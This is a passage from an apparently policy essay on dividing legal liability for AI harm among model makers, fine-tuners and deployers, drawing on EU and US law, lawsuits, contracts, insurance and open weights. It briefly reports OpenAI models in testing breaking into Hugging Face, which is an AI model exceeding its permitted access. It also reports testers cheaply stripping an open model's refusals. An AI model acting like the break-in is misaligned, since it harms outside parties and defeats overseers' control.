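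In that debate, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, described the withdrawal as "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay for the damage. She wants a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued shortly before the debate that the Act's fines punish companies without compensating victims.

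Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook and Europe is falling behind American and Chinese developers. But Axel Voss, a German conservative also from her side, proposed an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

Benifei has the better argument on compensation. The AI Act can help an injured person indirectly, because a court may presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules. But the amendment that Kokalari helped negotiate postponed the high-risk rules, so victims will have to wait for much of that help.

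The new product rules are a stronger answer to van Sparrentak than the AI Act, which Kokalari relied on. Where the directive is in force, someone injured by a defective AI product has much the same claim as someone burned by a defective charger. The comparison fits the summer's break-in at Hugging Face less well, because Hugging Face is a company and cannot claim under the directive, and because OpenAI was still testing the models that broke in. The 2022 proposal might have helped Hugging Face prove causation, but only if the company first showed that OpenAI was at fault.

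## The case for leaving the split to courts, as in the United States

The United States has no general statute that divides responsibility for AI harm among the companies that build, fine-tune and deploy a system. Injured people sue under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which is mostly state law developed by judges case by case. Supporters think this suits AI better than fixed categories like "provider" and "deployer", because the technology and the companies' roles change too quickly for such categories to stay accurate. A judge can instead ask what each company controlled, what it knew or should have known, and whether it took reasonable care.

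Under this approach, a court would consider whether C tested the merged model, what the tests showed, and whether C knew that people would use the model for medical advice. Whether C's merge counted as 10^12 operations or 3 × 10^25 would not matter.

Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that courts already have most of the tools they need. People make deliberate choices at every stage, from the goal the training optimises to the deployer's instructions and the monitoring after release. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker chooses the sides and how likely each one is, but not which side will come up. A court can therefore ask the same questions about every company: whether the choice was its own, whether that choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how large its share of the responsibility should be.

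In one of Hilbert's examples, a user asks a web-searching chatbot about a school shooting, then looks for a map of a particular school and for local gun shops. The chatbot doesn't connect the requests. If the company that designed the chat interface had removed the chatbot's memory between turns, Hilbert would shift responsibility from the base model maker to that company. A rule that always held the maker responsible would give the wrong result in that case.

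### What an injured person must prove

Suppose D also offers its symptom checker in the United States, and an American patient takes a wrong dose. The patient could sue for negligence or under product liability law.

In many states, the patient must prove a design defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. That may be easy against D, which could have added a filter that blocks any dose above the recommended maximum. It is much harder against A, because an expert would have to show that different training would have prevented the error at reasonable cost.

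A claim for failure to warn may work better against A. If A had found in testing that the model confuses doses for adults and children, but left this out of its documentation, the patient would not need to explain how A could have trained a better model. The patient would still have to show that a warning would have changed what B or D did.

The component-parts rule protects suppliers whose part was sound. As the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a supplier answers for harm done by the finished product in either of two situations:

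- The part was defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

If A's model was sound and D gave it bad instructions, A is not liable. But if A's engineers had helped D write those instructions, A could be liable even though its model was sound. The rule puts responsibility on those who made the decision, but it also gives suppliers a reason not to help customers who need it. The EU's amended Article 25, by contrast, obliges suppliers to help.

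The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a car seat, because it is unclear what counts as a defect in the model. One wrong dose in 10,000 answers may be tolerable in a general assistant but a defect in B's medical version.

A supplier can also argue that somebody changed the product after release. This defence is usually weak if the change was foreseeable, and a company that publishes weights expects people to fine-tune them. A's defence would be stronger if B had removed safeguards A had built in. In such a case, Hilbert would shift some of the original maker's share to the modifier, but notes that product liability law still focuses on the moment of sale and needs clearer rules for what happens later.

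### How states divide the damages

When several companies are at fault, the jury usually assigns each one a percentage of the blame. State law then determines how much the patient can collect from each company, and these laws differ widely.

Suppose the American patient's loss is $100,000, of which $60,000 is medical bills and lost wages and $40,000 is pain and suffering. B is bankrupt and A is out of reach, so only D can pay. The table shows what the patient could collect from D in a negligence case.

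| Rule | D is 40% at fault | D is 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| California: joint liability for financial losses only | $76,000 | $84,000 |
| Texas: joint liability only for a defendant more than 50% at fault | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Florida: each defendant pays its own share | $40,000 | $60,000 |

In Texas, D would owe $50,000 if the jury put its share at 50%, but the full $100,000 at 51%. D's lawyers would therefore try to blame A, which might not be in court to defend itself. Florida also lets juries assign fault to absent companies, and the patient then loses the share assigned to those companies. Under the EU directive, the patient could collect the full amount from D in any member state.

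### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, the company's two founders and Google. The claims against Google led to the most important American ruling so far on an AI supplier.

According to Garcia's complaint, the founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety policies. They left in 2021 to start their own company. Google later supplied that company with cloud computing in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to the company's model, and it rehired the founders. Few legislators would have written a category for a firm that was the founders' employer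 and later their company's supplier, investor and licensee. This is a good argument for letting a judge look at the whole relationship.

In May 2025 the court allowed the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component part. The plaintiff alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. The court said these allegations supported the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its component into the app. It contrasted them with an earlier case, in which a company's work with a carmaker to design car seats was not enough by itself to show substantial participation.

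The court also said that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public, a limit that matters to anyone who publishes AI research. The court relied on a case in which makers of generic drugs had copied another company's label. A might cite this part of the ruling in its defence, but the comparison is imperfect because the generic makers copied information, while D's product contains a modified version of A's weights.

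Google also faced a claim for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had documented the dangers of LaMDA. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida found that this could show knowledge, and that Google's services went beyond routine business because it had adapted them to one customer's needs. The court distinguished a Supreme Court case about Twitter, which had offered terrorists the same service as everyone else. By this reasoning, a base model maker that sends engineers to build a customer's product would probably be more exposed to such a claim than one that sells the same API to all customers.

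The court accepted a product liability theory for the app. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) quotes the court's reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app. The court was also not prepared, at that stage, to treat the model's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. If a higher court did so, claims against every company in a chain could become much harder to win.

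The court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and decided only which claims could go ahead, not whether Google had done anything wrong. Garcia's lawyer called the component-parts ruling historic, while Google denied having created or managed any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

The parties never had to prove their versions, because Garcia agreed to settle with all the defendants, as a court filing showed on 7 January 2026. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy reported for CNN that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

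Another ruling reached a supplier through agency law, which makes people answer for those who act on their behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Hilbert doubts that agency law can easily reach the company further up the chain whose training shaped the software's behaviour.

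### State governments against OpenAI

Florida's Attorney General sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global*. The ten counts include negligence and strict liability for both defective design and failure to warn. Because OpenAI trains the model and runs the product, the state doesn't have to divide responsibility between a maker and an independent deployer, but it does have to separate the roles of related companies. One manages subscriptions and another owns the core intellectual property, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

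Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. They accuse it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and seek penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to the product, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Consumer protection law suits claims against the company that deals with the public. In the symptom-checker case, it would apply to D if D had promised patients that the app was safe, but A and B may never have told patients anything.

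California's suit of 16 November concerns an earlier stage. Blycha and colleagues say the state claims that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. The suit follows the July break-in at Hugging Face and other alleged attacks. A ruling could clarify what care a base model maker owes outsiders before anyone else modifies or deploys the model. But like the other suits, it involves no independent fine-tuner or deployer.

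### California's rule against blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, the California statute AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains the concern that self-learning systems can behave in ways developers and deployers did not foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame.

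Air Canada tried such a defence in 2024, when it argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. Supporters of AB 316 at the University of San Diego (2025) told California's governor that the bill only clarified what even its opponents thought the law should be.

The statute applies to A, B, C and D however much computation each used, unlike SB 53, which has a compute threshold. But the statute doesn't create a new duty or determine anyone's share. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. D can therefore argue that B's training data caused the wrong dose, but not that the model acted on its own.

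The ban may therefore make less difference than it appears. D could still argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, which is close to saying that the model did something nobody expected. But D would have to discuss its own precautions, and the patient could respond with evidence of tests that D had skipped. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted, which seems fair.

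### Developers and deployers in the AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) would create a federal claim alongside state law. It would hold developers liable first, and deployers mainly for substantial changes or deliberate misuse. The bill borrows heavily from American product liability law. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product, and strictly liable for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A developer would escape strict liability if a substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm, so A could not use that exception if its training contributed even slightly.

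A deployer would be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise can't be made to pay for the harm. The deployer could then seek reimbursement from the developer, including legal costs, though it would recover little from a bankrupt company. This protects the patient as joint and several liability does in the EU.

The bill is less clear when both are at fault. It makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". If D caused 40% of a $100,000 loss, a court would have to decide whether the patient could collect everything from D, as "jointly and severally" suggests, or only $40,000, as "portion" suggests.

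The two roles also fit the symptom checker badly. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. B and C would qualify if their changes were substantial, and D would qualify because it designed the app. Nearly everyone would be a developer, and since the bill has no rule for dividing liability among developers, judges would still have to do that case by case.

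Much would also depend on the intended use, because a use the developer intended doesn't count as misuse or substantial modification. If A doesn't specify an intended use for its general-purpose model, the court must infer one from the target market and how A distributed the model, so A would have a reason to exclude medical advice explicitly.

The bill has not moved since its introduction in September 2025. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as still before the Senate Judiciary Committee.

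### Attempts to override state law

No federal statute had overridden the states' AI laws by the end of November 2026. President Trump tried to weaken those laws in December 2025 with an executive order that, among other things, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The courts have not settled the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it in May before any court had ruled.

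Congress could override state law, but its members disagree about how much. A bipartisan House draft in June would have blocked some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senate negotiators worked on a different bill that would combine a federal duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

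The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act of Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law and state rules for deployers. Ordinary negligence and product liability claims should therefore survive, and AB 316 probably would too, because it concerns a defence in court. Laws like SB 53 are at greater risk. On 19 November Trahan proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal law does, and Democrats will control the House from January. The Senate draft threatens case-by-case law more than the House bill does, because its duty of care might replace the states' own standards if the final wording is broad enough.

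### Slow cases and unanswered questions

Garcia's case lasted 15 months and ended without a ruling on whether Google had supplied a defective part. Other courts can consider the May 2025 order, but they don't have to follow a single trial judge. Settlements can also distort the law. Companies have most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the cases that reach judgment may give a misleading picture of what companies owe.

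Hilbert describes a long chain much like the symptom checker's, with separate companies for data, base training, fine-tuning and deployment, and concedes that a plaintiff would struggle to prove each company's share. One solution Hilbert suggests comes from American law on polluted land, under which companies that contributed to the pollution must pay unless they can show that they owe less. In the AI chain, A and B would have to explain their own training runs, for which they have the records. Hilbert also wants courts to presume a defect when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. These changes would bring American law closer to the EU directive, and they suggest that courts need some help from legislators.

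Courts in different states can also reach different answers. The eight October suits alone could produce conflicting decisions about the same chatbot, and the table above shows how much the state where a patient lives can matter even when juries agree on the facts. A company like D could not work out its liability without knowing where its future patients live.

Supporters reply that rules made from real disputes fit better than rules made in advance. In *Garcia*, the judge drew a useful line between published technology and services tailored to one customer by examining an actual relationship. The AI Act's drafters had years to think about fine-tuning and still left it unclear whether C is a provider. States can also learn from one another's successes and mistakes. Not every case settles, either. Hilbert describes one against Meta and Google over social media design in which a jury awarded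 compensatory and punitive damages.

I find this reply convincing on how to divide blame, where details matter and a fixed rule can easily be unfair. It is weaker on prevention, because B needs to know what to test before it publishes a model, and a ruling three years later comes too late. It also assumes that somebody will sue. If examining the models would cost more than the patient lost, probably nobody will, and the court will never get the facts it needs to make a rule. State attorneys general can partly make up for this by suing on behalf of many people at once, but so far they have sued a defendant that built and ran the whole product itself.

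## The case for settling the split in advance by contract, insurance or treaty

A company knows its own part in an AI product better than a court can reconstruct it years after an accident. On this view, the companies should agree early on who tests what and who pays, and then insure their shares. A few paragraphs in a contract between D and its supplier could settle questions that would otherwise take a lawsuit and several expert witnesses. An insurer could charge D less if D tested its dosing advice well. For losses too large for any company or insurer, governments could set up a fund, as they have for oil spills.

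Agreements made in advance can also fit unusual supply chains without new legal categories. But companies can't bargain with parties they don't know about, and insurers can only insure risks they can price.

### Model licences and API terms

A company that rents a model usually accepts the maker's standard terms. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's business terms, which limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's terms are comparable. Suppose D had rented its model, paid €20,000 in fees that year and then had to pay the French patient €100,000. Even if the model had caused the whole loss, D could recover at most €20,000 from the maker under such terms.

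The makers are more generous about copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to bear the cost of intellectual property claims against their business customers. According to CSIS, these indemnities do not cover bodily injury, discrimination or defamation. The distinction makes some sense, because a maker knows what it trained the model on but not what its customers will do with it. But D still has no indemnity for bodily injury, the harm a symptom checker is most likely to do.

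Makers also restrict how customers may use their products. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare may not use it to analyse medical images, and should not rely mainly on its output when making decisions about a patient. An app that advises patients without a doctor's involvement would probably conflict with these terms.

The terms for published weights vary much more. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024 under its own licence, while the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a short standard text for open-source software.

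| Terms | Maker's liability to the user | Forbidden uses | Indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business customers | Up to twelve months' fees | Several, depending on the product | OpenAI covers intellectual property claims against the customer |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | None, as far as the law allows | Several, including unlicensed medical practice | The user covers claims against Meta that arise from the user's use or distribution |
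| DeepSeek, R1 | None | None | None |

An indemnity like Meta's can undo a court's division of liability. Suppose A had published its weights on such terms, and a court set A's share of the patient's €100,000 at 20%. A could ask B to reimburse that €20,000 as well, because the claim arose from B's distribution of a modified model. If the clause is enforceable, B pays for a fault in A's training that B could not have seen.

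None of these terms limit what the patient can claim. They only decide which company bears the cost afterwards.

### Conflicting licences in a merged model

C's merge combined two fine-tunes of A's model, and each may have its own licence. Suppose both fine-tuners chose Creative Commons licences. B's forbids commercial use, while the other allows it but requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms. C cannot comply with both, because keeping B's ban would add a restriction that the other licence rules out, and dropping it would break B's licence. D runs a business, so in either case it would be using B's work without permission.

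The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, B would have to show that D had agreed to the licence, which is difficult when D downloaded the weights from C's page and never visited B's. If only one of the two licences contains an indemnity, nobody can say how much of the merged model it covers, because every weight in that model is a mixture of weights from both originals.

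### Model terms from the AI Office

Standard clauses written by a neutral body could reduce some of this confusion. Under Article 25, as reproduced by the European Commission, the AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and must publish any such terms free of charge. It does not appear to have recommended any by early December 2026. In June, Schnurr still treated the terms as something the AI Office might develop.

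Other EU templates are easy to confuse with the ones that Article 25 provides for. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* also contains clauses for cloud contracts, and JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* describes an optional set for buyers of AI.

The 2026 amendment is also slightly inconsistent, because it added AI models to the supplies that require a written agreement but not to the list of supplies that the model contract terms may cover. The AI Office could probably treat an AI model as a "component", which is already on that list.

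Schnurr suggests that good terms might have the supplier volunteer some information, such as news of an update or a newly discovered fault, because a customer cannot ask about something it doesn't know exists. The customer could request other information, such as logs after an incident. Each request would have to serve a specific duty under the Act, so that a supplier with thousands of customers would not have to answer large numbers of speculative questions.

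Existing terms can fall well short of this. Under a version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, OpenAI notifies customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do. An update that made dosing advice slightly worse but left every feature in place might not require notice.

### Weak customers and missing contracts

Few companies make leading models, so even large customers have little bargaining power. CSIS reports that big companies routinely accept terms from these makers that they would refuse from any other supplier. It also cites a British study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which found that standard clauses move liability away from the large makers and leave small and medium-sized companies with burdens they cannot pass on.

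Customers struggle to get information as well as money. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a checklist for recruiting software built on another company's model. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describes difficulties, before and after launch, in getting the technical information needed to show that such software complies with the AI Act. If a bank with its own compliance department finds this hard, a start-up has little chance of negotiating better terms.

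The makers have a reasonable defence for limiting their liability. They cannot yet estimate what their customers' products will cost in claims, and a maker that accepted unlimited liability would have to charge everyone more, including customers who only write advertising copy. D could pay extra for a higher limit only if the maker offered one, and a company that sells the same API to everyone has little reason to negotiate with a small customer. Voluntary template contract terms would help D decide what to ask for, without obliging anyone to agree.

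Contracts do even less for people outside the chain. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million of computing for community defences. The two companies had no contract, and OpenAI had not agreed to the request when CSIS described it. D is in much the same position towards C.

### Insurance and the new AI exclusions

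Insurance can pay an injured person even if the responsible company has little money. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they did not exclude them. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers once covered hacking losses in the same unplanned way, then excluded them and sold separate cyber policies.

Insurers are now doing something similar with AI. Some, including several of the largest in America, have asked regulators for permission to leave AI risks out of the policies they sell to companies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

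| Date | Company or body | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | AIG, Great American, W.R. Berkley | The Financial Times reported their requests to exclude AI risks |
| January 2026 | Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording | An optional exclusion for generative AI took effect |
| April 2026 | Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers | The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests for exclusions |
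| July 2026 | Insurance Services Office | Its parent company, Verisk, confirmed work on exclusions for AI agents |

The standard exclusion, form CG 40 47, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from coverage under a general liability policy. It applies to bodily injury as well as harms such as defamation. If D sold its symptom checker in the United States and its insurer had added this form, the policy would not cover harm to a patient from a wrong dose.

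Berkley went further and proposed to exclude any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because the other side's lawyer mentioned AI. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a similar clause that also excludes defence costs, so D would have to pay its own lawyers even if it won.

Not every insurer that asked for an exclusion will use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers in Britain now promise AI cover explicitly. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Policies that don't mention AI are risky for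 customers too, because they leave a court to decide whether they cover a claim. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

Companies can also buy separate AI policies, but their coverage limits are low. Armilla, which specializes in such policies, covers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company covers up to $50 million. An add-on from the insurer AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so it might suit B. It does not cover companies that use someone else's service, such as a deployer that rents a model through an API, which is the company least able to inspect what it is using.

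Base model makers cannot buy nearly enough cover either. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in October 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. Makers can set up their own insurance companies, but that only moves money within the group. If A had such a company and went bankrupt after a disaster, the victims could collect no more than A had put into it.

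Insurers could also make products safer by demanding precautions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company makes its cover conditional on a safety certificate, with outside tests every quarter. But a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, summarised by the think tank CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and rarely enforced strict security. CSIS replies that cyber insurers lacked good data and a way to check their customers' claims, and it wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems. That idea comes from Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the study, but it addresses a real weakness, because an insurer that cannot check how D tests its app has no basis for giving D a discount.

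### The price of rare, large losses

Insurers can cover accidents cheaply if the accidents happen independently. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a €1 million loss. It should expect 10 claims a year, worth €10 million in total. If the losses are independent, it will face more than 20 claims only about once in 600 years, so €20 million is enough for almost every year.

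Suppose that all 1,000 deployers use the same base model and that a fault in it causes all the losses at once. The average loss is still €10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. It needs 50 times as much money in reserve, which is expensive to hold. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

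In practice, nobody knows the 1% figure either. If the true chance is 0.1%, a fair premium before costs is €1,000 a year, and if it is 3%, the fair premium is €30,000. Past cases don't help much in estimating the size of a loss, because false or misleading AI output has cost companies from 812 Canadian dollars, in the Air Canada chatbot case, to many millions.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that insurance policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as it did for cyber risks. They are probably right about ordinary accidents like the symptom checker's, because insurers will learn from the claims as they accumulate. But insurers may have to set a price for a fault that affects thousands of companies at once before one has ever happened.

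### How oil and nuclear law limit and share the cost

Governments have dealt with rare, large losses by channelling liability, which means making one party responsible for the damage and protecting others from claims. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the owner of a tanker is liable for oil pollution without proof of fault. Victims generally cannot claim from the crew, the charterer or the salvage company. The ship's size determines the limit on the owner's liability. Tankers carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must be insured, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

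A fund pays for damage above the owner's limit, and some states have joined a supplementary fund as well. The treaties express the amounts in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth roughly $1.40. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the owner's limit is

4.51 million + 631 × (100,000 − 5,000) ≈ 64.5 million SDR

| Source of the money | Total available, including the rows above | Share of a 500 million SDR loss |
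|---|---|---|
| Shipowner and its insurer | 64.5 million SDR | 64.5 million |
| 1992 Fund | 203 million SDR | 138.5 million |
| Supplementary Fund | 750 million SDR | 297 million |

Victims of this spill would be paid in full in a state that has joined both funds, but would receive only 203 million SDR, or about 41% of their losses, in a state that has joined only the first. The limit on the owner's liability does not apply if the owner caused the damage deliberately or recklessly.

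Nuclear law concentrates liability even more. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, only the operator of a power plant is liable for an accident, even if the company that built the reactor supplied a faulty one. Victims know whom to claim from, and suppliers don't have to buy insurance for a loss the operator's policy already covers.

The United States has its own nuclear liability system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. As CSIS describes it, the operator's own insurance pays first, then a pool that all operators pay into after an accident, and finally the federal government. A July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, sketches an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants governments to require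 AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must.

AI has no comparable treaty. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its members to provide remedies for human rights violations, but it does not channel liability or create a fund, and no international AI agreement of 2026 appears to do either.

### Channelling liability to a base model maker

Some of these features would suit base model makers. Few companies make leading models, so a regulator could require each one to have insurance and contribute to a pool. Victims could claim from the insurer without first finding out which company in the chain was at fault. A shared pool would also give the makers a reason to watch one another's safety, because each would pay for the others' disasters.

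But oil and nuclear law place liability on the company running the ship or the plant, not on the one that built it. In the symptom checker case, D most resembles a plant operator, and A is closer to the reactor builder that nuclear law protects. Channelling liability to A would reverse that arrangement and give B, C and D less reason to be careful, unless A could recover money from them. The oil convention lets the shipowner recover money from others, while nuclear law mostly prevents the operator from doing so. The analogy works better when the maker runs the model itself, as OpenAI did in July.

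Enforcement would also be harder. A port can turn away a tanker that has no insurance certificate, and inspectors know where every reactor is, but nobody checks a certificate when D downloads model weights. CSIS makes the related point that a reactor accident happens in one place, while a faulty model can cause losses in thousands of businesses with no regulator in common.

Lawmakers would also have to define what triggers the fund. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to losses of about $1.4 billion. A fund for AI disasters could lead to similar disputes over whether thousands of wrong answers were one event or many, and whether the model caused them.

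Setting the cap is also difficult. A ship's size is a rough guide to how much oil it can spill, but the computation used to train a model is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A cap based on A's revenue would be close to zero if A gave its weights away. If the cap were too low, victims would go uncompensated or taxpayers would have to make up the difference, and makers would have less reason to prevent the largest disasters.

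A fund for smaller injuries might be easier to run. Hilbert mentions vaccine regulation as a precedent for closing gaps in AI liability. In the United States, people injured by certain vaccines can claim from a fund without proving fault. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents pays for the fund. But the programme relies on a list of injuries that vaccines are known to cause. No such list exists for AI, and the French patient would still have to show that the wrong dose came from the app.

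Any fund also needs regular contributors. A levy of 0.5% on €200 billion of annual AI sales would raise €1 billion a year, but A would pay nothing on weights it gives away. The oil funds avoid a similar problem by collecting from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea, not from shipowners. An AI fund could collect from cloud companies and large deployers, which are easier to find than everyone who has published a model.

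## Whether publishing the weights should end the maker's responsibility

Once company A has published its weights, it cannot see or change the copies that B, C and D use. Some people conclude that A's responsibility should then end, or at least shrink. Others think A should have to take more care than a maker that keeps its weights private, because it cannot correct a mistake later.

### Why release might end it

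Publishing the weights permanently removes a maker's power to monitor use, improve its filters or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison by the British government's AI Security Institute. A law that still required the maker to take these steps would make nobody safer. It would only discourage the maker from publishing, and the public would lose the benefits of open models.

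A hospital, for example, can run a downloaded model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building and no supplier can replace the model overnight. Open models are also cheap. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost $0.28. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. Projects like these probably earn too little to pay for liability insurance.

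Supporters also argue that anyone can inspect a published model. B can put thousands of medical questions to A's model before building on it. But Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. B could therefore discover that the model recommends a wrong dose, but could not search the training documents for the source of the error.

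The argument is strongest for people like C. While legislators were negotiating the AI Act, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and other open-source organisations warned that some proposals would create impractical barriers for contributors. C earns nothing from its merge, so even a small risk of a claim could stop C from posting it.

### Why it might not

Testing before release matters more when the weights are published. If a maker finds and repairs a fault a month after launch, a closed model's users have been exposed to it for a month, but a published model can go on exposing people for as long as anyone runs an old copy.

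Users can also remove a published model's safeguards cheaply. In November 2026, the chairmen of two US House committees reported on Chinese open models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog's summary of their report, gives test results for the newest model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). For an estimated $4,400, testers cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

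The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks this autumn with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker is the first to blame. But if the tool used a downloaded copy of the model, DeepSeek had no way to cut off the attacker's access.

Many makers also publish for business reasons. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how cheap, open Chinese models spread around the world, and how wide use leads to improvements and still more use. A company that gives away food to win customers has to pay if the food makes people ill, and it is hard to see why free weights should be different.

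These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different duties. The maker cannot monitor or recall published weights, but before publishing them it can test the model, filter its training data and document known faults. A fair rule would drop the duties that require control after release and keep those the maker can meet beforehand.

### The exemptions in the AI Act

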